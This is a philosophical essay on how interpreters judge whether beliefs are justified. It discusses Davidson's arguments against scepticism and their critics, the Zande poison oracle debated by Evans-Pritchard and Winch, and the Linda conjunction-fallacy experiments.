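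Withdrawing a reason can change how a person regards their other reasons. Korcz's doubtful lawyer rejected the argument about the murder weapon because of the cards. If the interpreter withdraws the cards, the lawyer accepts the argument and keeps her belief. The interpreter might infer that the belief had rested on the argument all along, when withdrawing the cards actually gave the lawyer a new reason.

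The interpreter also can't run both halves of the experiment on the same lawyer in the same state. Once he has learned that he misread the cards, he may trust his judgment less in general and inspect the argument more critically than he would have before. She could try each half on a different lawyer, but then she would have to assume that they reason alike.

Usually she can't experiment. She sees the lawyer read the cards, announce that his client is innocent, and later work through the argument and nod. This is compatible with every row of the table. The timing suggests that the cards produced the belief, but the argument may since have become its basis, as the Nobel Prize did for the admirer of Neruda.

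A closer view of the episode wouldn't necessarily show what the belief rests on. Moore discusses an example from George Pappas in which technicians can use a machine to give a man beliefs. The man is working on a jigsaw puzzle and has almost worked out where a piece goes when they make him believe that it goes there. He puts it in. Anyone watching would say that he had worked it out, and so would he. To find out whether his reasoning made any difference, we would have to know what he would have believed without the machine, or with different evidence about the puzzle. Neither situation occurred, so a record of what happened can't include what he would have believed in it.

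Davidson denied that there are strict laws connecting reasons with beliefs, which would let the interpreter calculate what the lawyer would have believed without the cards from a description of his state of mind. Davidson did accept rough generalisations, so she has to use those. For example, people who consult cards before a decision tend to go by them, and lawyers tend to care whether arguments are sound. Which generalisation fits this lawyer depends on how he is disposed to reason, so she has to assume something about that to apply either one.

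She can support the assumption with what she has seen him do on other occasions. Suppose she has twice watched him drop a theory about a case after a colleague found a mistake in it. She will probably expect him to give up his belief in his client's innocence if the argument for it fails, and judge that he is justified in holding it. His sister, who has seen him cancel a holiday because of the cards, will expect him to keep the belief and judge that he isn't justified. They may agree about everything he said and did that day, and neither has seen what he does when an argument fails but the cards still support his belief.

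## The all-knowing interpreter and the claim that most beliefs are true

The lawyer's interpreter and his sister disagree about whether one of his beliefs is justified. Both assume he is right about most other things, such as that eight people are dead and that courts try people for murder. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), Davidson argued that nobody could be wrong about most things, and that every belief a person holds is therefore justified to some extent.

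1. Only a belief can be a reason for holding a belief. A person can test any of her beliefs against the others, but she can't step outside them all and compare them with the world.
2. An interpreter can understand a speaker only by finding him largely consistent and largely right, by the interpreter's own standards.
3. An interpreter who knew everything about the world would use the same method and get the same result. Since her standards are correct, the speaker really is largely right.
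4. So most of anyone's beliefs are true, and there is a presumption that any belief which fits with most of the others is true.
5. Anyone who wonders whether her own beliefs are true must know what a belief is. If she reflects on this, she can see that beliefs are mostly true, so she has a reason to presume that hers are.

Even if most of Kurt's beliefs are true, it doesn't follow that any of them is justified. Davidson moves from truth to justification when he says that there is a presumption in favour of each belief that fits with the rest. He goes further when he says that Kurt himself has a reason to rely on this presumption. If nine out of ten entries in an old encyclopedia were true, any given entry would probably be true, but a reader who knew nothing about the encyclopedia would still have no reason to trust it.

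A consistent set of sentences can be false, as in a well-made novel, and Davidson agreed. But his claim was about beliefs, which are states of people with sense organs and have causes in the world around them. He also denied that all true beliefs amount to knowledge, because some may not be justified enough, or in the right way.

### An interpreter who knows everything

Kurt's interpreter finds him largely right by her own standards, but her standards may be wrong. Two medieval astronomers could understand each other while agreeing that the sun goes round the earth. Davidson accepted that people often share mistakes, but he denied that they could share mistakes about nearly everything. To show this, he imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what would cause Kurt to accept any sentence. She still has to work out what Kurt means, which she does in the usual way.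 She too finds him largely right, and because she knows everything about the world, she can't be mistaken about the facts she judges him by.

In their 1985 article "Davidson's Theism?", Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected that the argument works only if an omniscient interpreter actually exists (Edward 2026, *Summary of some responses to Donald Davidson's omniscient interpreter argument against skepticism*). If she is merely possible, the argument shows only that Kurt would be mostly right in a world that contained her, and he may be mostly wrong in ours.

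Edward describes two attempts to rescue Davidson. Anthony Brueckner supposes that the interpreter lives in another possible world and knows all about every possible world, including ours. Steven Reynolds imagines a world almost exactly like ours, in which Kurt has the same beliefs but an omniscient interpreter also exists. She finds that most of his beliefs are true there, so most of them must be true here too, because the two worlds hardly differ.

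Reynolds's reply is good up to a point, since a silent observer would make no difference to whether it is raining. But it assumes that she could interpret Kurt. Ludwig objects that a sceptic who accepts everything Davidson says about interpretation can still deny that an omniscient interpreter is possible. Suppose Kurt is wrong about nearly everything. An omniscient interpreter who could understand only people she found largely right could not understand him, although neighbours who shared his mistakes might do so easily. We can therefore be sure that she would understand Kurt only if we are already sure that he is mostly right.

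*Davidson's Epistemology* (Sosa 2003) discusses a related criticism by Barry Stroud. Stroud thought Davidson had established only that no interpreter could find a speaker massively wrong, judging by the interpreter's own beliefs, and not the stronger claim that no speaker could be massively wrong. But he thought the weaker claim was enough to stop scepticism from getting started. Nobody can consistently think "I believe that it is raining, and it isn't raining", and he thought that, similarly, nobody can consistently think that most of the beliefs she attributes to herself are false.

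Sosa agrees that the stronger claim doesn't follow from the weaker one, but thinks the weaker one does little to answer the sceptic. Suppose someone lists the numbers 2, 5, 7, 3 and 8. None of these numbers could have been greater than 10, but she could have listed a number greater than 10. Similarly, even if Kurt can't coherently suppose of any particular belief of his that it is false, he can still coherently suppose that he might be massively wrong.

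Davidson eventually gave up the omniscient interpreter. In a reply to A. C. Genova, which Sosa quotes, he regretted such "sorties into science fiction" and said he could make his case better without the interpreter.

### Rain, snakes and the brain taken overnight

Davidson's other argument was already in the 1983 essay, and Brons (2016), in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*, considers it the more important of the two. Davidson held that in the simplest cases a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. Kurt learned to say "Es regnet" when it rained, and this is why the sentence is about rain. If rain regularly causes him to believe that it is raining, he is usually right when he believes it.

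Sceptics sometimes argue that since any one of our beliefs about the world may be false, all of them may be. Davidson called this a fallacy. Bueno (2005), in *Davidson and Skepticism*, defends the inference and accuses Davidson of contradicting himself. Bueno considers a counterexample from Dagfinn Føllesdal, in which any speaker at a conference may talk for longer than average, but they can't all do so. He answers that the average depends on all the speakers, whereas the sceptic's inference concerns beliefs that are independent of one another. But Davidson denies that beliefs are independent in this way. On his view, Kurt can be wrong about rain on one occasion only because he is usually right, so Davidson hasn't contradicted himself.

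Sosa's better objection is that a person might be born with a disposition to say "snake" when a snake is in front of her. If that were enough for her to understand the word, she could have beliefs about snakes that no snake had helped to cause. Davidson would have to show that this is impossible, and he later conceded that his case depends partly on "a view of the way people are".

The sceptic's favourite example is a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that produces all its experiences. Suppose Kurt has always been such a brain. Bueno takes it that he would then have much the same beliefs about his surroundings as he has now, and that they would be false. Davidson's account implies that he would have different beliefs. What regularly causes the brain to accept "Es regnet" is some state of the computer, so the sentence is about that state, and the brain is usually right about it. (Hilary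 Putnam had argued along similar lines in 1981.)

Bueno objects that Davidson begs the question. An interpreter can start only by taking a speaker's beliefs to be mostly true, so her method can't be used to answer someone who doubts that they are. This objection is fair to the argument about the omniscient interpreter, but less fair to the argument about causes, which at least explains why a thought is about rain rather than a computer. A sceptic who says that the brain falsely believes it is raining has to explain how its thoughts came to be about rain, which it has never encountered.

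Sosa's version of the story avoids this difficulty. He imagines that demonic technicians took remote control of someone's brain only a few hours ago, while the victim slept. Suppose this happened to Kurt last night. He learned German in real rain, so his words still mean what they meant yesterday. He still has thousands of true beliefs, for instance that rain is wet and that Greta lives next door. But this morning he also believes, falsely, that it is raining, that his window is open and that Greta is waving at him. Davidson can therefore be right that most of Kurt's beliefs are true, even though everything Kurt thinks he sees is an illusion.

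McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, attacks from the opposite direction. He argues that if Davidson were right about charity, traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds wouldn't arise, which he considers absurd. Davidson accepted that they don't arise, so the objection will persuade only people who are surer that scepticism makes sense than that interpretation requires charity. The story of the overnight capture makes sense, and Davidson can accept it. He only has to deny that a person could have been wrong about nearly everything all along, and it is much less obvious that anyone understands that possibility.

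McGinn also has an alternative to charity, which is to attribute perceptual experiences to the speaker before beliefs and meanings. An interpreter who knew from studying Kurt's eyes that rain looks to him the way snow looks to other people could conclude that whenever it rains, he believes it is snowing. She would then find him regularly wrong about the weather and know why. Davidson couldn't use experience in this way, because he thought of it as one of the causes of belief, with no separate role in fixing what a belief is about or in justifying it.

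### Can an experience be a reason?

Davidson's claim that only a belief can be a reason for a belief sounds wrong at first, because if someone asks Kurt why he thinks it is raining, he will point at the window. Davidson agreed that Kurt's sensations help cause his belief, but he thought that explaining a belief's cause doesn't explain why it is justified. In his example, someone has a sensation of a green light flashing. Other people who know about the sensation can infer that a green light is probably flashing, but the person himself can use it as evidence only if he believes he is having it, and then his evidence is a belief. Davidson asked whether the sensation would still justify his belief about the light if he believed he wasn't having it.

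Howard-Snyder, in *On an 'Unintelligible' Idea*, replies that nobody thinks an experience justifies a belief merely by causing it. Philosophers who think experience can justify belief always add a further condition, for example that the person wouldn't have the experience unless the belief were true. An experience also doesn't have to be true or false to support a belief. If Howard-Snyder's wife pinches him, he feels a pain and believes he is in pain. The pain isn't true or false, but it makes his belief extremely likely to be true.

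Howard-Snyder also distinguishes between being justified in a belief and being able to show that one is. Davidson asks how a person could tell that her beliefs are true, and answers that she could appeal only to other beliefs. That may be how she would defend them, but it doesn't follow that only other beliefs can justify them, unless, as Leite holds, being justified largely consists in being able to defend one's beliefs.

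John McDowell's disagreement with Davidson, best known from *Mind and World* (1994), is about what experience is. On McDowell's view, when Kurt looks out of the window, he takes in the fact that it is raining, rather than just having a bare sensation. He affirms this fact when he forms the belief that it is raining, but he could take it in without affirming it if he had been told that a film crew was spraying his street. So his experience has the same content as the belief and can support it, though the experience isn't itself a belief.

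Davidson answered that such an experience would have no subjective probability, since taking something in doesn't involve any degree of confidence that it is so. He couldn't see how a state that assigns no probability to rain could give Kurt evidence of rain. Howard-Snyder points out that only belief, disbelief and the states in between have subjective probabilities. So requiring anything that justifies a belief to have a subjective probability assumes that experience can't justify beliefs.

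Hannah Ginsborg, in "Reasons for Belief" (2006), defends Davidson by distinguishing two senses of "reason". Suppose Kurt infers that it has rained because the street is wet. His reason in the first sense is the fact that the street is wet. His reason in the second sense is a state of mind, his belief that the street is wet, which makes it rational for him to conclude that it has rained. Ginsborg argues that an experience can be a reason in the first sense, because facts about what one sees can count in favour of a belief. But Davidson's claim was about the second sense, and she thinks it survives McDowell's criticism. If the street looks wet to Kurt but he has no view about whether it is wet, he hasn't committed himself to anything from which he could conclude that it has rained.

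Ginsborg's point is convincing for a belief that Kurt infers, but it is less clear that he must commit himself to anything before believing what he plainly sees. This matters to an interpreter who wants to know whether he is justified. Kurt might be watching the rain while Greta, behind closed curtains, just has a hunch that it is raining. Their other beliefs about the weather might be the same. An interpreter who counted only beliefs as reasons would then have to look for a difference in what they believe about themselves, such as Kurt's belief that he can see the rain. It seems more natural to say that Kurt's belief is better justified because he is looking at the rain.

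### The astrologer's share of the presumption

Suppose Davidson is right that most beliefs are true, and that this creates a presumption in favour of each one. Sosa objects that the presumption would cover an astrologer's beliefs as well as an astronomer's. Davidson can reply that the presumption is easier to defeat in the astrologer's case. But then the difference between them depends entirely on what defeats a presumption, which his argument doesn't address. Someone who formed a belief for no reason, and knew too little about the subject to have any reason to doubt it, would apparently be justified.

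Davidson had said that the presumption grows with the number and importance of the beliefs that a belief coheres with. In "Afterthoughts", written in 1987, he made this harder to use by saying that coherence is nothing but consistency, and that anyone's beliefs are bound to be largely consistent. Colin's belief in his horoscope may be consistent with everything else he thinks, so an interpreter cannot tell it from Ruth's belief in the alibi by consistency alone.

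In "Afterthoughts", Davidson also regretted calling his view a coherence theory, and thought it a "plain blunder" to have called it a theory at all. He had told the philosopher Richard Rorty in 1983 that he would drop the label if Rorty gave up the pragmatist theory of truth, and Rorty had done so. Davidson said he had set out to describe how communication works, not to refute the sceptic, and that anyone who accepted his description could tell the sceptic to get lost. He still held that beliefs are by nature mostly true, and that all evidence for a belief must come from a person's other beliefs. Brons therefore reads him as offering a coherence theory of justification rather than of truth. On this reading, the fit between Kurt's belief about rain and his other beliefs justifies him in holding it but doesn't make it true.

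A later retraction matters more for justification. In 1983 Davidson said that a person need only reflect on what belief is to have a reason to think that most of her basic beliefs are true. But hardly anyone has reflected on this in the way he had in mind. In a reply to Thomas Nagel, he called this part of the argument a mistake because it seemed to imply that only people with the correct philosophy could have knowledge. He now said that we are justified in taking our perceptual beliefs to be true, even when they are false, and that the underlying source of this justification "is not itself a reason".

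Sosa thinks this makes Davidson close to a reliabilist. Kurt is justified in believing that it is raining because beliefs of this sort are mostly true, whether or not he has ever thought about why. The new position also makes the disagreement with McDowell less urgent, because Davidson now allows that something other than a reason can justify a belief, even if only beliefs can be reasons.

It also means that Kurt is justified on the morning after his capture, when everything he seems to see is false. Most internalists would agree. But this verdict rests on the reliability of perceptual beliefs in general. If the interpreter counted only the beliefs Kurt has formed since the technicians took over, she would find almost all of them false. She faces the generality problem again, because Davidson's account doesn't specify which group of beliefs to count.

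### Fifty beliefs out of a thousand

Suppose Colin has 1,000 beliefs and 900 of them are true. (Davidson said that there is no useful way to count beliefs, so the numbers are only an illustration.) If someone picked one of them at random, there would be a 90 per cent chance that it was true. But if 50 of the 1,000 came from horoscopes, all 50 could be among the 100 that are false, even though about 95 per cent of his other beliefs would then be true. His overall record doesn't help to defend these 50 beliefs, because an interpreter who questions them has picked them out by their source, not at random.

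The beliefs people argue about are also rarely the kind to which Davidson's argument about causes applies most directly. Rain causes beliefs about rain, but Bueno points out that numbers don't cause our beliefs about them. Saturn has no influence on criminal trials, so beliefs about that influence must have other causes. The connections between Colin's astrological beliefs and simpler ones can explain what the astrological beliefs mean without making any of them true.

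An interpreter who knew which 900 of Colin's beliefs were true would still not know which were justified. One of the 900 is his belief that the defendant is innocent, which he holds because of a horoscope. A few of his 100 false beliefs may also be justified, such as one about a train time that he got from a reliable timetable with one misprint. To tell which beliefs are justified, she would have to find out what each belief that interested her is based on.

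## The Zande oracle, the Linda problem and apparent errors of reasoning

An interpreter who finds out what a belief is based on may think the reasoning is bad. She then has to decide whether the agent reasons badly or she has misunderstood him. Philosophers have argued about this choice using two famous cases. One is an anthropologist's account of how the Zande of southern Sudan put questions to a poison. The other is a study in which two psychologists asked students about a woman called Linda.

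### Questions put to a poison

The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of southern Sudan on and off between 1926 and 1930. Wheater writes in *Module 4 Author Contribution* that Evans-Pritchard wanted to challenge the prevailing view that "primitive" and "civilized" people are fundamentally different. In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), he explains that the Azande blamed many misfortunes on witches, who they thought had an inherited power to harm others. They also understood ordinary causes. If a granary fell on people sitting in its shade, they knew that termites had eaten through its supports, and they used witchcraft to explain why it fell just when those people were sitting there.

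The Azande consulted oracles to find out who was bewitching them. The oracle they trusted most was benge, a poison made from a forest creeper. The Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* describes how an operator held a fowl by the beak and poured in the poison, while the questioner sat nearby and spoke to the poison. They did this away from their homes to keep the matter secret and avoid pollution and witchcraft.

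Suppose a sick man wants to know whether his neighbour has bewitched him. He tells the poison to kill a fowl if the neighbour is guilty, and the fowl dies. He then needs a second test, in which he tells the poison to spare another fowl if the neighbour is guilty. The oracle has given a verdict only if one fowl dies and the other lives.

The second test stops a batch of poison that is too strong or too weak from favouring one verdict. Suppose that the deaths have nothing to do with witchcraft and that the poison kills nine fowls in ten. With a single test, 90 per cent of the accused would seem guilty. With two tests, a guilty verdict requires a death and then a survival, and an innocent verdict requires a survival and then a death. Each has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent, and the other 82 per cent of consultations give no verdict. But the second test doesn't show that the deaths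 have anything to do with witchcraft, since a poison that killed at random would also give consistent verdicts some of the time.

When the two results conflicted, or later events contradicted a verdict, the Azande could explain this by saying that someone had gathered the wrong kind of creeper, the poison was old, the operator had broken a taboo, or a witch had interfered. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) quotes Evans-Pritchard's comment that noticing an error in one mystical notion "merely proves the correctness of another and equally mystical notion".

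### Is the sick man justified?

Suppose the sick man gets a consistent verdict against his neighbour and believes it. He grew up among people who trust the oracle. His parents taught him how to use it, and princes settle legal cases by it. He has also done the check he was taught to do. Evans-Pritchard thought that the Azande "reason excellently in the idiom of their beliefs" but have no other idiom in which to question those beliefs.

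Many internalists would therefore judge the sick man justified. A reliabilist would disagree, because if there are no witches, every guilty verdict is false. One could reply that the sick man formed his belief by trusting his parents, who are mostly right about crops and rivers, but this only raises the generality problem again.

An internalist also has to consider the oracle's failures that the sick man has seen. He explains them away, as a chemistry student does when she blames a wrong result on a dirty flask. She can wash the flask and try again, and she can find out whether it was dirty without relying on her result. Similarly, the sick man can replace old poison. But if he says that a witch interfered, the obvious way for him to check is to consult another oracle.

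Evans-Pritchard observed that the Azande seldom asked the oracle questions whose answers they could easily check. The way they chose suspects also made its verdicts seem more accurate than they were. His article *Witchcraft* explains that people who were ill tended to ask the oracles about socially undesirable people, who therefore tended to be the acknowledged witches. Nobles were immune from accusation. So even an oracle that answered at random would mostly have convicted people whom their neighbours already suspected, and its agreement with those suspicions was not independent evidence that it worked.

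It therefore helps to separate the man's belief about his neighbour from his belief that the oracle is reliable. If he is justified in trusting the oracle, he is probably justified in believing a verdict that passed both tests. His trust in the oracle has weaker support, because it rests on testimony from people who hadn't tested it well either. But it is hard to say what else he should have believed when everyone he knew trusted it and nobody had suggested a better test.

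### Winch and the contradiction about clans

Overing's *Introduction* summarises Evans-Pritchard as holding that Zande beliefs about witchcraft and oracles are logical but mistaken. One part of these beliefs seems illogical, however. The Azande held that witchcraft passes from father to son, and members of a Zande clan are related through the male line, so if one man is proven to be a witch, every man in his clan should be one too. The Azande saw that this seemed to follow but didn't accept it. Evans-Pritchard said they didn't feel the contradiction as Europeans do because they had no theoretical interest in the subject.

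*Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (2011) describes the dilemma that many philosophers have found here. Either the Azande use a different logic, in which contradictions are acceptable, or we must accuse them of irrationality. Evans-Pritchard's own evidence suggests a less dramatic answer. A convicted man's relatives could say that he was a bastard and so not really one of them, and people also thought that witchcraft in a man could remain "cool" and do no harm. These replies make sense only if the Azande saw where the inference was leading and wanted to block it. The Azande didn't work out a general theory, but as Thagard and Nisbett (1983) point out in *Rationality and Charity*, logic permits inferences without obliging people to draw all of them.

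The philosopher Peter Winch gave a more radical answer in "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964). According to the *Synopsis of Winch*, he denied that Zande ideas about witchcraft are a theory the Azande use to seek "a quasi-scientific understanding of the world". He held that if a European presses these ideas to a contradiction, the European has misunderstood, not the Azande. He also denied that Zande crop magic is a failed attempt at agricultural technology.

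The blog post *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014) argues that Winch was criticising Evans-Pritchard for comparing both science and Zande thought with reality and finding that only science agreed with it, not simply for disagreeing with the Azande about witches. Winch thought that what counts as real depends on how people use the idea of reality in a particular way of life. If he is right, we can ask whether the sick man followed Zande procedures properly, but not whether those procedures are any good by our standards of evidence.

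A later article, also called *Understanding a Primitive Society*, questions this kind of argument. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein had claimed that religion is a "language game" with its own standards of reason, so that nobody can criticise it from outside. Some critics saw this claim as a subtle way to evade criticism. The article suggests that Wittgenstein might not have accepted this use of his idea, and that he would have been wrong to do so.

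Evans-Pritchard's evidence also supports reading verdicts about witches as claims about what happened. According to his article *Witchcraft*, a witch found guilty of murder could pay compensation. People who demand compensation from a particular man seem to believe that he caused a death. Winch could reply that their idea of causing a death by witchcraft isn't ours. That is surely true, but the accused man still has an interest in whether he did it.

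Winch's use of the Azande became notorious. Sharrock observes in *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality* that critics bring it up at least as often as followers of Wittgenstein do. Winch can also be read more modestly, as describing what it takes to understand the Azande rather than forbidding anyone to disagree with them. On this reading, his advice about what to find out before criticising the sick man is good, and an interpreter can follow it without giving up her own view of poison.

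### Henderson's explicable beliefs

Charity would encourage the sick man's interpreter to conclude that he doesn't believe anything so strange. *A New Approach to Charity* describes the danger that such an interpreter makes other people say only what she would say herself, which critics have called cultural imperialism. In this case she might decide that the poison ritual is a way of expressing anger at the neighbour. She could then agree with the sick man instead of attributing an error to him, but she would be ignoring what he told her.

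Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, proposes that interpreters need charity only to produce a first rough translation. Charity no longer constrains them once they begin to explain what people believe and do, and refine the translation to fit. Even at the start, charity is only a special case of what he calls the principle of explicability, under which interpreters should attribute beliefs and practices that they can explain. Toadvine, in *Hermeneutics and the Principle of Explicability*, describes this as a scheme that includes the principle of charity and explains its limits.

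The interpreter can easily explain why a man brought up among people who trust benge would trust it too. So she can translate his words about witches straightforwardly, even though she thinks what he says is false. Henderson's principle resembles the principle of humanity, which also allows intelligible errors, but Henderson's doesn't require her to imagine that she would have made the same error in his place.

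A belief can have an explanation without being justified. Upbringing explains the sick man's trust in the oracle, and hope explains Barry's belief that he will get an A, but only the sick man has anything like evidence. This distinction gives Henderson's proposal an advantage for anyone interested in justification. An interpreter who follows Lewis's version of charity comes close to assuming that people's beliefs are justified, whereas one who follows Henderson assumes only that they have explanations, and can judge whether a belief is justified once she sees its explanation.

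Delpla (2002) thinks that social scientists don't need a special principle of charity, because parsimony offers the same benefits without the same objections. By this standard, we shouldn't attribute a separate logic to the Azande, since their lack of interest in a general theory of clans is enough to explain what they said. Parsimony helps less with the oracle, because the explanations "he believes what his elders taught him" and "he is performing a ritual of anger" are about equally simple.

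### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave students a short sketch of an imaginary woman. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and has a degree in philosophy. As a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and she joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia which of two statements was more probable:

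- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Eighty-five per cent chose the second statement. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. This is the conjunction rule, and Tversky and Kahneman said that people who break it in a direct comparison commit the conjunction fallacy. They thought the students had judged how well each statement matched the description of Linda, a habit they called the representativeness heuristic.

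As evidence, they had asked other students to rank a longer list of statements by how much Linda resembled a typical case. The average rankings by resemblance and by probability were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. This shows that the students were responding to resemblance, but not that they made a mistake, because the rankings would also match if they had taken "probable" to mean something like "fitting".

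Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many people do read "probable" in some such way. Dictionaries connect the word with what is plausible or credible as well as with mathematical chances. People also expect what they are told to be relevant, and Linda's degree and politics are irrelevant if the question is only about the conjunction rule. So they look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant.

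Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the conjunction rule. They then asked the students to explain "probability" as if to someone who didn't speak German well. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical explanation.

This is good evidence that the word is ambiguous, but it doesn't show that all of these students reasoned correctly. Their most common explanation, given nine times, was "possibility". If it is possible that Linda is a feminist bank teller, then it is also possible that she is a bank teller, so taking "possibility" strictly doesn't make the ranking any better. "Plausibility" is a better defence of their ranking, since a detailed story can be more plausible than a bare statement in the sense of fitting together better.

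Both pairs of researchers varied the question to find out what people were doing.

| Study | What respondents did | People | Rated "bank teller and feminist" higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | Rated each statement from extremely unlikely to extremely likely | 119 | 82% |
| Tversky and Kahneman | Did the same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
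| Tversky and Kahneman | Chose which statement to bet on to win $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Hertwig and Gigerenzer | Ranked the statements by probability | 24 | 88% |
| Hertwig and Gigerenzer | Estimated how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each statement | 23 | 13% |
| Hertwig and Gigerenzer | Estimated the probability for Linda, picked by chance from 200 such women | 24 | 67% |

A student might also have read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist", and then the answer would break no rule. The words "whether or not" should exclude this reading, but 57 per cent still rated the conjunction higher. The bet doesn't mention probability, but 56 per cent still chose the conjunction. This suggests that neither misunderstanding explains all the answers, though each version excludes only one of them. Some who bet on the conjunction may have thought that the other bet would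 lose if Linda was a feminist, and some who saw "whether or not" may have been rating plausibility rather than probability.

When people estimate how many of 200 women are bank tellers, they are unlikely to misunderstand the question in either way, and few break the rule. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect with other questions, which they explained by saying that thinking about a definite number of cases helps people see that one group includes the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested this explanation by leaving out the number of women, and only 16 per cent of 25 people broke the rule. When they kept the 200 women but asked about probability, 67 per cent did. So the word "probability" itself seems to affect people's answers a great deal.

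The ambiguity of "probability" can't be the whole explanation, because Tversky and Kahneman got high rates of error without using the word. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Sixty-five per cent gave a higher figure for the second question, although "percentage" is a mathematical word, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer count it as one. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for numbers out of 100 men instead, the rate fell to 25 per cent. The fall is hard to explain unless many students in the first group had made a mistake that counting helped the others avoid.

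Tversky and Kahneman also had people bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Players would win $25 if the sequence they chose came up anywhere in 20 rolls. Sixty-five per cent of those who played for real money preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can't be more likely. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that players may have thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds in any order. The longer sequence would then be the better bet, since its mix of colours has about an 8 per cent chance of coming up in six rolls, while the shorter one's has a 4 per cent chance in five. But the instructions referred to sequences on successive rolls, so this would be a careless reading. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 other students arguments for both answers, 76 per cent accepted the correct one.

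Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found significantly fewer violations in the Linda problem when they offered mild incentives. The incentives may have made people think harder, but a reward for the right answer also implies that there is one, which makes the mathematical reading more likely. So this result doesn't show which of the two explanations is correct either.

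The students who broke the rule probably included both people who misunderstood the question and people who reasoned badly. Whether a particular student was justified depends on what she believed. If she believed that Linda's being a feminist bank teller made the more plausible story, she had good grounds for this in the sketch, but if she believed that it was more likely to be true, she had overlooked a simple and decisive reason against it. She would have given the same answer either way, so an interpreter who knows only that 85 per cent of students gave that answer can't tell which of the two she believed.

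### How much irrationality can an interpreter find?

Tversky and Kahneman proposed a test for individual cases, on which a wrong answer is a fallacy when most people who give it would agree, after a suitable explanation, that they had made a real error and not just misunderstood the words. They thought that psychologists should use "interpretive charity" but shouldn't invent excuses that the respondents wouldn't accept. One student who admitted that the conjunction rule was valid told them, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." The student could have misunderstood the question or been looking for an excuse.

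The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought that no experiment of this kind could show people to be fundamentally irrational. He argued in 1981 that our standards of good reasoning rest on human intuitions about which inferences are acceptable. He concluded that ordinary people must be able to reason by those standards, much as native speakers know the grammar of their language even though they sometimes make mistakes. On his view, a student who gets the Linda problem wrong has either misunderstood the question or failed to use an ability they have.

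Thagard and Nisbett reply that reasoning isn't like grammar. English grammar hasn't improved over the last 400 years, but methods of reasoning have, and people without statistical training vary greatly in how well they reason about statistical problems. A question about two hospitals supports their reply better than the Linda problem does, because most people already accept the conjunction rule in general terms. People tend to say that a day with an unusually high proportion of boys is no more likely at a hospital with 15 births a day than at one with 45. It is more likely at the smaller hospital, because small samples vary more. Someone who has never grasped this has yet to acquire the relevant ability, so his mistake isn't a failure to use it.

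Thagard and Nisbett distinguish five strengths of the principle of charity. The weakest only forbids interpreters to assume in advance that people are irrational, and the strongest forbids them ever to reach that conclusion. Thagard and Nisbett defend the middle one, which allows an interpreter to judge people irrational only if she has an empirically supported account of what they are doing instead. They reject the strongest version and the next strongest, which demands overwhelming evidence for such a judgment. One of their examples is Hegel's claim that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. An interpreter who translated the contradiction away would miss his point, since he meant to challenge the principle that contradictions can't be true.

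The philosopher Stephen Stich offered a different limit. He held that when we attribute beliefs to someone, we presuppose that they are like us in relevant ways. We can imagine making the mistake about Linda ourselves, so we can easily describe it as a mistaken belief. Only errors that we can't imagine making undermine the attribution of beliefs. The limit therefore depends on the interpreter, since someone with more imagination, or more experience of fallacies, will find more people intelligible.

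Davidson's claim that an interpreter can recognise error only against a largely rational background is easier to reconcile with these experiments than Thagard and Nisbett suggest. Banner defends a version of it, on which we can judge someone irrational only if we share many beliefs with him. The experiments seem to bear this out. Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people about the tennis champion Björn Borg, and 72 per cent ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "Borg will lose the first set". To check that people understood these statements, they showed 56 others some possible results and asked which statements each result fitted. Nearly everyone answered correctly. They could then say that the first group had made an error about probability, because they had evidence that people understood English and tennis perfectly well. (The two groups were different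 people, so they also had to assume that both understood the statements in the same way.)

So an interpreter needs to find a good deal of sense in someone's thinking before she can find a fallacy, but she can't infer from this where the fallacies will be. Thagard and Nisbett are right that only evidence can show whether people handle sample sizes well. They are less convincing against Davidson when they say that we can understand a people's belief that swamp light is spirit without supposing that their belief system has any truth in it. To understand the belief, we need to know that it is about swamp light, and we would hardly know this if the people who held it were usually wrong about where the swamps were.

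### Whose standard?

Thagard and Nisbett call an inference rational if it follows the best rules available, and they say that when we judge behaviour irrational, we judge it by the principles we currently hold. They cite Ian Hacking's claim that the modern ideas of probability and evidence are barely 300 years old. A merchant in 1500 who ignored the size of a sample would therefore count as irrational, although nobody could have taught him better. It seems harsh to call him unjustified as well. An interpreter can judge him by his standards, his community's or her own, and the results may differ.

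The sick man who gets a consistent verdict from two fowls is justified by his own standards and by those of other Azande. Evans-Pritchard, who didn't believe in witches, would say that the man reasoned well from a mistaken starting point. An interpreter who requires evidence that the method works will say that the man isn't justified.

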